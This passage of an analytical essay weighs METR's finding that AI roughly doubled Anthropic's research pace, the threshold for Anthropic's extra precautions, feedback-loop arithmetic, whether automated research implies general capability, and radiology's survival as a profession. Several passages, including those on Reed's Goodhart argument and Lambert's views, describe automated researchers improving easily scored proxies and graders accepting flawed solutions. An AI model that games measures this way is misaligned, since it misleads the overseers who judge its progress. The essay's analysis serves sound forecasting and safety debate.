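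METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic cut some material from the public version, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. This explanation is plausible, but also convenient for Anthropic. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, so readers can see its conclusions without the redacted reasoning behind them. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

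### Public and unreleased models

The best public scores have risen much more steadily. On Epoch AI's own index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so any recent acceleration in the public frontier is small. (Epoch AI did find an earlier one, in the spring of 2024. METR's baseline starts at about the same time, so METR is comparing Anthropic's present pace with a period that was already fast.)

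The findings differ partly because Epoch AI tracks the best model from any company, while METR compared Anthropic with its own past. A company that starts behind its rivals and catches up will accelerate even if the industry does not. In the spring, Todd noticed that Claude Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's chart of its own models, but was roughly on trend on a chart of every company's models. A commenter on his post pointed out that both charts used the same Anthropic data, so the tests could not explain the difference.

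METR's estimate also falls, to 1.4, when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. The second is that Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did. The rivals' scores would then exaggerate their past progress, and Anthropic's own history would be the better baseline.

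The other reason is that the public data lacks the newest models. METR saw scores for three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that training ended in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4. Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

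Mowshowitz argues that these models change the shape of the trend as well as its slope. The public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The invented scores below show how extra models can rule that out.

| Month | Score if the old pace had continued | Best public model | Best model, including unreleased ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
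| April 2026 | 155 | 161 | 161 |
| July 2026 | 157.5 | 163.5 | 165.5 |
| October 2026 | 160 | 166 | 170 |

The best public model jumps 6 points above the old trend in April and stays that far above it. The best model overall rises further above the trend, to 8 points and then 10, so its developer's models are still improving faster than before. Other companies have unreleased models too, so the public index may be missing an acceleration across the industry. METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so it can't show whether the industry as a whole has sped up.

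The philosopher Toby Ord accepts some acceleration but thinks it is smaller. He argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports that allowing for this gain reduces the acceleration to about 1.4, a separate calculation from METR's 1.4 for all developers. In the invented table, the best model gains 20 points in a year when the old pace would have given 10, for a ratio of 2. Without the 6-point jump in April, the ratio is 14 / 10 = 1.4.

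But large training runs also produced jumps before October 2025, and the old pace includes them. Removing a jump from only the recent period makes that period look too slow, unless the Mythos run was unusually large even for an industry in which training runs grow every year. Todd thought it might have been, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster is evidence against this. With only a year of data, the measured pace depends heavily on the timing of one large run. Epoch AI faced a similar choice when it studied the public index, and tested a model that let reasoning systems have both a higher starting level and a different slope.

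Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. People who trust METR's judgement should therefore take the finding more seriously too, but Ord cannot examine that evidence himself.

Whether progress is "twice as fast" also depends on the scale. An index point is a product of the statistical model, like a point of IQ, so going from 160 to 170 may not be the same improvement as going from 130 to 140. A different but equally reasonable scale could add or remove a bend in the trend. METR also worries that the AECI mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so messier work may not have sped up as much. The index could also understate the speedup. Rodriguez notes that mathematics scores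 have not accelerated much, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

Measures that don't depend on benchmarks are harder to interpret. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the combined rate would rise towards 10-fold as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, even if neither company sped up. Todd also found that the price of renting AI chips, which normally falls by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. Better algorithms would raise the price by making each chip more useful, but so would a surge in demand for existing coding agents.

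### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's two main numbers, a doubled pace and AI's 80% share of the increase, imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. If the old pace is 1 and the present pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, and 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67.

One could also divide the doubling into two factors that multiply together, which means taking the shares on a log scale. AI's factor is then 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 and the factor for everything else is 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15. METR's guess is too rough for the difference between 1.67 and 1.74 to matter. The other inputs matter more:

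| Total acceleration | AI's share | AI's multiplier | AI's multiplier, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 80% | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| 1.3 (would not surprise METR) | 80% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 3 (would not surprise METR) | 80% | 2.14 | 2.41 |
| 1.4 (Ord's figure) | 80% | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.33 | 1.41 |

The last row shows why Tadepalli's objection matters. He had earlier tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced that the acceleration was real. His later criticism is about its cause. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, because their extra ideas are worth little if nobody can test them. When he counts the added R&D compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

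The formula for software progress shows roughly how. If uplift is 3 and the lab also triples its R&D compute, software progress goes 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3 times as fast. With the uplift alone, it would go 1.8 times as fast. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI, in line with Tadepalli's result. He says his result does not depend on this exact equation.

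METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute Tadepalli's argument, because the compute that trains a finished model is separate from the compute that tests ideas along the way, and a lab can shift chips from one to the other. But his argument starts from what a company has reason to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did. In a sense, AI also deserves credit for the extra compute if Anthropic found it worth buying only because agents had made its researchers so productive. Distinguishing the effect of compute from the effect of agents is still useful for policy, because a rule that limited R&D compute would remove much of the acceleration even if it left every agent in place. Tadepalli concludes that his result favors such rules.

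Tadepalli's argument also makes METR's estimate of the pace of AI progress easier to believe. Suppose AI multiplies the overall pace by 1.67 and better software supplies half of progress. Software progress must then go about 2.3 times as fast, since (2.33 + 1) / 2 ≈ 1.67. If R&D compute grew only at its old rate, this would take an uplift in researcher productivity of 2.33^(1/0.55) ≈ 4.7, well above anything the more careful productivity studies have found. If R&D compute rose in step with uplift, an uplift of 2.3 would be enough.

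### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic has committed to extra precautions once AI speeds up its research past a threshold, which Rodriguez describes as making two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. METR relied instead on other evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

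Anthropic was less confident in its August report, where it rated the risk from automated research as "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's best task-based tests had saturated by then, so they could no longer show how much more capable the models had become. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research. It said publicly that AI had made the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

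The private version was more doubtful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

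METR was right about this. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 0.03, and METR's interval for the AECI runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" will probably imagine a figure of about 1.5 and assume there is some time left before the precautions are due. But METR thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a month before the report came out, might already have crossed the threshold.

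Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on what the factor of two compares. Rodriguez's description compares the present pace with the past pace, and METR's central estimate of 2 just meets that test. The public wording of the August report, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), compares the pace of research with what it would be *without AI*. By that measure, METR's figures fall short, at 1.67, or 1.74 if AI's share of the acceleration is calculated on a log scale. If that share stays at 80%, the total acceleration would have to reach about 2.7, or about 2.4 on a log scale, before AI's own contribution was a factor of two.

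The result also depends on the baseline period. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, after progress had already sped up. If it included the slower years before then, the current pace would be a larger multiple of the baseline, and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold more clearly.

For a safety threshold, comparing the pace of progress with the past seems more useful than comparing it with what the pace would be without AI. When a new model arrives sooner, security staff have less time to prepare, whether the cause was AI, extra chips or a clever idea. The comparison without AI better suits a different worry, that the company is becoming dependent on systems that help build their own successors. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the report with Anthropic's policy and said she thought the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

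McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its policy and what new security steps it is taking. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its sale of shares that it has crossed the line, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company also said it is still evaluating the implications. Anthropic therefore now accepts that the condition for its extra precautions holds, but it is still unclear whether those precautions are ready.

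### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A lab that has doubled its pace might stay at the new pace, speed up again or slow down. Rodriguez describes how a lab that makes two years of progress in one year could go on to make the same amount in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. This requires each improvement in AI to speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

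Economists call the balance between these forces the returns to research effort. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when a lab doubles all the research effort it has ever put in. Efficiency here means how much useful AI work the lab gets from a given set of chips. Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Each doubling of efficiency lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next few go as follows:

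| *r* | Effort for the next doubling | AI researchers available | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | Twice as many | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times as much | Twice as many | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | Twice as many | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

If the value is above 1, the loop speeds itself up until it hits some other limit, but below 1 it fades, even though AI systems do all the work and keep getting better at it. Full automation of AI research therefore doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion.

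Because research depends on experiments as well as researchers, the loop needs a higher *r* to accelerate. In Greenblatt's formula, twice as many researchers with the same R&D compute produce only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as much research. If *r* = 1.5, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.59 times as much effort as the one before. If compute didn't matter, each doubling would take 1.59 / 2 ≈ 0.79 times as long as the last, and progress would accelerate. With compute fixed, it takes 1.59 / 1.46 ≈ 1.09 times as long, and progress slows. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8. This threshold is probably too high, since better software also reduces the compute that many experiments need. But the calculation assumes that AI systems do all the research, and at Anthropic people still do the most important parts. By Amdahl's law, the work people still do limits the overall speedup,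 which weakens the loop further.

METR looked for limits that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The finding also covers only a year. Returns to research effort could be too low to sustain a feedback loop and still cause no obvious obstruction in that time.

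The AECI can't yet settle the question either. METR's method fits one bend, in October 2025, with a straight line after it. A single permanent gain in a lab's speed would produce that pattern, but so would the first year of a self-sustaining loop, because a gentle curve looks straight over a short stretch. METR saw signs that some growth rates have risen further recently and lists them among the reasons its estimate may be too low.

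Researchers have begun to model the feedback more formally. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper on how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining. Naam thinks the feedback is five to ten times too weak for that.

Simple arithmetic can illustrate a claim like Naam's. Suppose an outside improvement makes research 10% faster, the better models that result add a fraction *g* of that gain, and each later gain is the same fraction of the one before. The loop sustains itself only if *g* is at least 1. Below that, the total gain is 10% / (1 − *g*). A loop five times too weak has a *g* of 0.2, so the original 10% becomes 12.5%. If the loop is ten times too weak, the total is about 11%.

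METR's result doesn't refute this, even if AI has already made Anthropic's progress 1.67 times as fast. Much of the improvement in Claude came from larger training runs and more chips, which investors and customers paid for. The better models then sped up research. So progress can accelerate a lot even with a weak loop, as long as spending on chips keeps growing quickly. If that growth slowed, a lab with a weak loop would lose most of its extra speed, while a lab with a strong one could keep accelerating with the chips it had.

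## Whether automating AI research would show general capability

Many forecasters expect AI systems that can automate AI research to be good at most other intellectual work too, immediately or soon afterwards. They have two reasons for this, which they often conflate.

General capability means competence across most intellectual work, including work the developer never specially trained the system to do. One reason to link automated AI research to general capability is that the research is so demanding that only a general system could take it over. On this view, automated research would be a *sign* that a general system already exists. The other reason is that automated research would be a *means* of building one, because even quite narrow systems would soon design a general successor. Someone who rejects both reasons thinks automated research would be *neither*, because narrow systems could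 run a lab for years and produce only better narrow systems.

If automated AI research is a sign of general capability, a general system already exists when labs no longer need people to do the research, but if it is only a means of building such a system, the wait could be weeks or decades.

### What AI research demands of a system

The case for treating automated research as a sign has two premises:

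- Human-level research takes long planning, judgement when feedback is poor, learning from few examples, and work with other people.
- A system with these abilities would have them in other fields too.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will be able to do most other jobs as well. Of 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists, they judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six, and for only one of the five most important. They then had GPT-4.5 label the tasks of 12 research occupations, and by its labels, much of that work also needed physical presence or complex computer use.

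But medical science is a poor guide to AI research. The most important task on their list is handling toxic materials safely, which AI researchers don't have to do. Without laboratory work, their argument depends on carrying out long projects, using computers and coordinating with others, so it matters whether AI research requires general versions of these skills.

Automating AI research may not show a general ability to plan over long periods. A project that lasts months is hard for a person partly because mistakes build up before anyone notices them. In software, tests can catch many mistakes within minutes, so an agent can make many of them and still finish. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks, as long as the results were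 easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. It also put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Together, these forecasts imply that the ability to finish an enormous software project isn't enough to replace a researcher.

It would be harder to automate AI research without good judgement when feedback is poor. Nathan Lambert, who has helped train openly published language models, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that the best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many measures at once, which he considers a very different skill from improving a single score. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant, lies in the last 1–3% of performance, because it is so easy to damage other abilities along the way. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*,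 he describes how a small set of artificial examples, meant to teach a model called Tülu 3 to follow instructions, also improved its mathematics and reasoning. An agent that checked only whether the examples improved instruction following would have missed this. But a lab with plenty of chips could run hundreds of tests on every new dataset and keep whatever helped, so it would need less judgement.

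People have to learn from few examples because they can read only so much, but an AI system can train on every public paper in the field and on its lab's records of past experiments, including the failures. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo names data efficiency and continual learning (learning on the job) as two especially plausible limits of current methods. But he isn't sure that AI needs to overcome either limit before automation dramatically speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo's timelines are short, so even someone who expects automated research soon thinks it might happen without two of the abilities that would make a system general. This makes it harder to treat automated research as a sign of general capability.

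Working with other people looks like the skill least necessary for automating AI research. If AI systems staff the whole lab, they mostly have to coordinate with copies of themselves. Lambert points out that somebody still has to win arguments over who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips. But if people keep that job, the lab has not fully automated the "decide" phase of research.

That leaves judgement as the best support for the first premise. The second premise is that good judgement in AI research would carry over to other work. This is a reasonable guess about people, since a talented physicist can usually learn to run a budget, but it is less safe for AI systems, which acquire their skills differently. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify.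 He also says the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, the process by which a model applies its training to new situations. Researchers therefore can't derive the second premise from theory, and have to look for evidence in what models do outside the areas their developers work on.

### Training for AI research directly

The main objection to the sign argument is that labs can train systems for AI research in ways that they can't for most jobs. The work is digital, it leaves detailed records, and a computer can score much of it. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply to Erdil and Barnett, adds other reasons why AI research might be among the first remote jobs to go:

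- It tolerates mistakes. Ninety-nine bad ideas do little harm if the hundredth is excellent, whereas a surgeon has to be right nearly every time.
- AI companies understand the work and own private data about it, such as the full history of their code.
- Researchers earn so much that a company could afford to replace them even with AI systems that are very expensive to run.

A narrow system could benefit from any of these advantages, which makes it more likely that one could automate AI research and so weakens automation as evidence of general capability. Suppose a general system would have a 90% chance of being able to take over a lab's research, and a narrow system only a 5% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 90 / 5 = 18, so someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the lab's system was general should raise that to about 82% after seeing it take over the research. If direct training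 gives a narrow system a 45% chance, the ratio is only 2, and the same person should move to about 33%.

Automating AI research would also be stronger evidence of general capability if the automation were more complete. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, separates three levels of automation by asking what would happen if all the people left. At "adequacy", AI systems would keep making some progress, however slowly. At "parity", losing the people would slow progress less than losing the AI systems would. At "supremacy", progress would go faster without the people. She thinks that if people stopped working on AI today, agents would probably get stuck and progress would halt within weeks, though she isn't certain. Adequacy would be poor evidence of general capability. Supremacy would be much better evidence, because people would no longer be compensating for any of the system's weaknesses.

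Even then, the measure of progress matters. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress "on relevant benchmarks". A system could meet that definition by raising scores that mean little outside the lab.

### Reed's argument that practice has to come from the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that labs may soon automate AI research but denies that this would rapidly produce a system that is superhuman in every domain. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed argues that an isolated lab would improve its models against its own tests, and the models would appear to approach superintelligence while their real abilities lagged behind.

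Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they practise, rather than building up a single general intelligence that makes them better at everything. Models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, for example, without coming close to practising law. Much recent progress has come from practice environments, which are artificial tasks scored automatically. According to Mechanize, the start-up Erdil co-founded, a single engineer spends a week building an environment to correct one observed failure. Reed sees no reason for this piecemeal process to end once AI systems do the research. He admits that training on such tasks may generalise better than he thinks, but he would have expected the labs to demonstrate it by now.

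Practice requires data, and Reed thinks the labs lack the right kind for most jobs. Code is the big exception, because a program on GitHub is the work itself. The internet contains plenty of commentary and advice on closing an investment round or negotiating with a militia, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, labs would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make AI as good at coding as it is, and he thinks most other work is in that position now.

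Better algorithms may learn more from less data, but Reed argues that even a thousandfold improvement doesn't help if there are no relevant examples to learn from. He also doubts that the labs have a strong record of making such improvements, since many past efficiency gains seem to have come from better data.

Reed also doubts that labs could simulate the missing practice. He argues that without access to the real task, an automated researcher can't tell whether the simulation has taught its model anything useful. Even in software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. His second objection, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Markets produce information that didn't exist beforehand, because people reveal what they want only by choosing. A lab therefore can't simulate how customers will respond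 to a new product if the customers don't know yet themselves.

Reed concludes that outside coding, the necessary data will come only as businesses use AI and agree to share the results, unless a lab recreates parts of the economy itself, for instance by building factories and having the workers wear cameras. Either route takes time and money. He still expects superintelligence eventually, but thinks it will come through slow deployment.

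### How far the replies answer him

Reed's argument is strongest against a lab cut off from the rest of the world, but real labs already have customers in many industries. Once a lab has some relevant data, the efficiency of its algorithms matters a great deal. If a model needs 100,000 worked examples to learn how to run an office, and pilot customers supply 500 a week, collecting them takes nearly four years. If automated researchers find a method that learns a thousand times as much from each example, the model needs only 100, and it has them by the second day. Neither method works without pilot customers, so Reed can be right that deployment is necessary even if he is wrong that it must be slow.

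Cotra expects an improvement of roughly this size. She predicts that AI systems produced by fully automated research could learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making chips, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would then mainly be deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. She doesn't assume that the lab stays isolated, so she and Reed disagree mostly about how much experience AI will need to learn a new skill.

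Reed replies that to develop an excellent learning algorithm, researchers need a diverse set of real problems to test it on, as evolution had. But evolution also supports the other side, because our ancestors never had to manage an office or fly a plane, yet it produced people who can learn to do both. A lab could similarly test how quickly its models learn unfamiliar games, languages and software, without including any of the jobs it eventually wants them to do. The dispute between Reed and Cotra largely depends on whether the lab's problems are varied enough for the results to carry over to those jobs, which is still an open question.

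Anthropic replies more simply that it expects the skills of systems able to automate AI research to transfer to the rest of science, but it gives no data to support this. Transfer to science is at least more plausible than transfer to everything, because chemists and AI researchers both have to design experiments and distrust surprising results. Those skills would be less useful for calming an angry client. Anthropic also accepts part of Reed's point about real time, since it says that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

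### Automated research as a means

Under the means argument, the automated researcher only has to be good at research. For the argument to hold, the researcher must find better methods, those methods must produce systems that learn new skills easily, and someone must give those systems the chance to learn them. Human researchers who aren't doctors already make models better at medicine, usually with doctors' help.

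The AI Futures Project's forecasts rely on converting research ability into general ability, a step that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls "very rough". The model also assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland suspects that modelling data properly would lengthen the group's timelines a bit, at least if synthetic data is a poor substitute for real data.

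Lambert questions whether automated researchers would make models more useful. Agents can already run experiments on their own to reduce a model's prediction error, but users don't necessarily find a model with lower error more useful. If an automated researcher can't measure usefulness, it will improve something it can measure instead. When Lambert was a doctoral student, he saw similar excitement about AutoML, a field that used algorithms to search for better model designs, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top researchers soon.

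He makes two further arguments that apply even if the measures are good. The first is that thousands of copies of similar models will tend to propose similar ideas, so each extra agent adds less. The second is that companies are unlikely to let agents control billions of dollars of computing power from start to finish. He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential, a pattern he calls "lossy self-improvement".

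METR later found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which counts against the linear forecast, at least for that company. The finding doesn't resolve Lambert's worry about measurement, because METR's estimate was also firmest for well-specified tasks. Lambert thinks AI could soon become a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, which many people would call AGI. His scepticism is about a runaway loop, so it shouldn't reassure anyone mainly concerned about office jobs.

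Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automated AI research could get very far by itself. Their reason is again the computing power that experiments need. They have no good estimate of how easily extra researchers could make up for a shortage of it, so they borrow a figure from US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If labour *L* and computing power *C* have equal weight, that gives:

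research pace = (½ *L*^(−0.43) + ½ *C*^(−0.43))^(−2.33)

With computing power fixed at 1, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers raises the pace only to 2^2.33, or about 5 times the original. Greenblatt's formula, by contrast, in effect uses an elasticity of 1, at which more researchers always help. Erdil and Barnett say that an elasticity of 0.7 would make a software-only loop fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Manufacturing may be a bad comparison, and they concede that the evidence is low-quality. But if they are right, automated researchers would have to discover a general system before efficiency had improved tenfold, or they would need more chips.

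### Cheap training and a badly run office

An AI system could find a way to train a $500 million model for $50 million and still manage a twelve-person office badly. It might pay one invoice twice, promise two people the same week off, and fail to notice that its best employee is unhappy until she resigns three months later.

It seems possible for a system to cut training costs tenfold without being able to manage people. If so, the cut isn't a reliable sign of general capability. A system working on training can run thousands of quick experiments and get a clear score for each, whereas a manager may have only a single unexplained resignation to learn from. Claude has already sped up a small piece of training code about 52-fold, and few people would take that as evidence that it could manage people.

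The same system could still help the lab build a good office manager. The lab could use its old budget for a training run that is effectively ten times as large, and Pachocki points out that over several years AI has become more intelligent as developers trained it on larger computers. But Reed quotes the researcher Zhengdong Wang's observation that each increase in scale used to bring "bundles of capabilities", while labs now have to work for each capability. If Wang is right, the larger run might give the lab a much better programmer but only a slightly better manager.

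The lab could also use the $450 million it saved to buy the missing experience. If recording an hour of real office work cost $100, the money would pay for 4.5 million hours, or more than 2,000 working years. The automated researcher would then have helped build an office manager despite having no insight into offices itself. The lab would still have to find thousands of offices willing to take part, so Reed's limit would apply to the project's speed.

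### Strength in mathematics

Mathematics is the best existing test of whether skill in one field spreads to others. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki said that progress in mathematics and physics pointed to a strong improvement in general intelligence. He has also written that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it, but that work on AI research is more urgent. If models became strong at mathematics while their developer focused on something else, that would suggest that skill had transferred from other fields.

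This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a lab can give mathematics research a lower priority and still train its models on mathematics. Many mathematical answers are easy to check, so the subject is well suited to automatic scoring. Lambert says that labs commonly pay for training data that looks practically identical to popular tests, and that once mathematics became a reasonable task for language models, labs quickly added similar techniques to their training data. Mathematics may therefore be another skill that models practised directly.

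Models' work in other areas has been less impressive. Human experts rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations, although those evaluations tested older models than the ones that produced the most striking results in mathematics. In March 2026 Lambert thought writing quality had mostly levelled off, because readers want conflicting things. Reed found that Claude writes persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. These are small or informal comparisons. Models have done better on broader tests. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks, though the economic effects of AI remained muted.

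According to Patel, a model has solved a famous open problem in mathematics. A few years ago it would have been easy to argue that only a generally intelligent system could do this, yet people still disagree about whether AI is generally intelligent. Automating AI research would be a better sign of general capability because the work is messier than mathematics. But claims that a task is too hard for a narrow system have often been wrong when the task was easy to score.

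### What each view predicts outside research

The three views make different predictions about a lab that has fully automated its research but obtains little new data from other fields:

| View | Other abilities on the day of full automation | Other abilities over the following year or two |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | The same system can already do most other intellectual work after a normal briefing | Further gains on an already broad base |
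| Means | There may be large gaps | The gaps close quickly, even in fields the lab never targeted |
| Neither | There are large gaps | The gaps close only where the lab can score results or already has good records |

Rising benchmark scores can't tell us which prediction is right, since an automated lab would raise them in all three cases. Better evidence would come from fields that nobody at the lab trained the model for and where success is slow or hard to score, such as running the twelve-person office. If the model managed the office excellently on its first day, that would support the sign view, while a bad first day would leave open whether automated research was a means or neither. The amount of experience the next few models needed to do the job well would then help decide between those two.

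Automating AI research may improve capability more in some fields than in others. An automated researcher might quickly build a system that excels at theoretical physics, where much can be done with existing records and calculations, but make much less difference to sales, where the evidence is what other people think. Forecasts that automated research will lead to "general" capability would be easier to check if forecasters listed the fields they had in mind.

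## What it means when other professions are not automated

Radiologists, translators and accountants still have jobs, and some people who expect a long wait for automated AI research treat this as evidence. Their argument goes:

- If AI were close to doing AI research, it would already have replaced workers in easier jobs.
- It hasn't replaced them.
- So it isn't close to doing AI research.

Erdil and Barnett at Epoch AI think that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, which gives the first premise some support. If research is one of the harder jobs, easier ones should be automated first. But the premise also assumes that work people find easy is easy for AI, and that employers replace people soon after AI can do their work. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument could be wrong about timing. Suppose AI takes over most office work in 2027 and AI research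 in 2028. In late 2026 all of those workers would still have their jobs, and someone using the argument would wrongly conclude that automated research was far away.

### Why a job survives

A job can outlast predictions of its end for at least four reasons:

- AI can't do the work well enough.
- Laws, insurers or payment rules require a person to do it.
- AI could do it, but organisations take years to change how they work.
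- AI makes the product cheaper, so people buy more of it and the workers stay busy.

Only the first reason bears directly on AI research, because labs face few of the other obstacles. No law requires a licensed researcher to approve a training run, and a lab's staff can use its newest models before customers can. Rising demand does matter, since a lab may want more researchers as they become more productive, but it matters more for interpreting the lab's hiring than for judging what its agents can do.

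People sometimes rely too heavily on slow adoption to explain why a profession has not been automated. A company can hire a skilled immigrant and get useful work from her within weeks, without redesigning anything. If an AI system could do everything she does, the company could use it in much the same way. So when a firm tries an AI system and drops it, the system may not have been good enough.

### Radiology

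Radiology looks like an ideal job for AI because the images are digital and much of the work is recognising patterns. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Gans, an economist who was there, distinguishes the prediction from the advice. Even if computers became better than radiologists at reading images, training more radiologists could still make sense.

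Hinton was partly right about reading images. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared over 700 radiology models. Most do a single task on one type of image, such as checking a chest scan for a broken rib, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens to cover a day's work. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

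Good test results have misled hospitals before. The FDA approved software for finding breast cancer on mammograms in 1998, and in trials doctors had done better with such software than without it. Researchers then studied 430,000 mammograms from ordinary clinics and found that the clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a later trial, specialists who saw the computer's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while those who read the same films without prompts caught 68%. Many seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

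Today's tools also need a lot of supervision. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that the tools aren't easing workloads fast enough to offset the shortage of radiologists. In a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, only 19% of respondents who had started using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

Meanwhile the profession has grown. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active US radiologists has risen by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa puts the 2025 average at $520,000, which is 48% above the 2015 average, though prices also rose a lot over that decade. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034,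 compared with 3% for all occupations.

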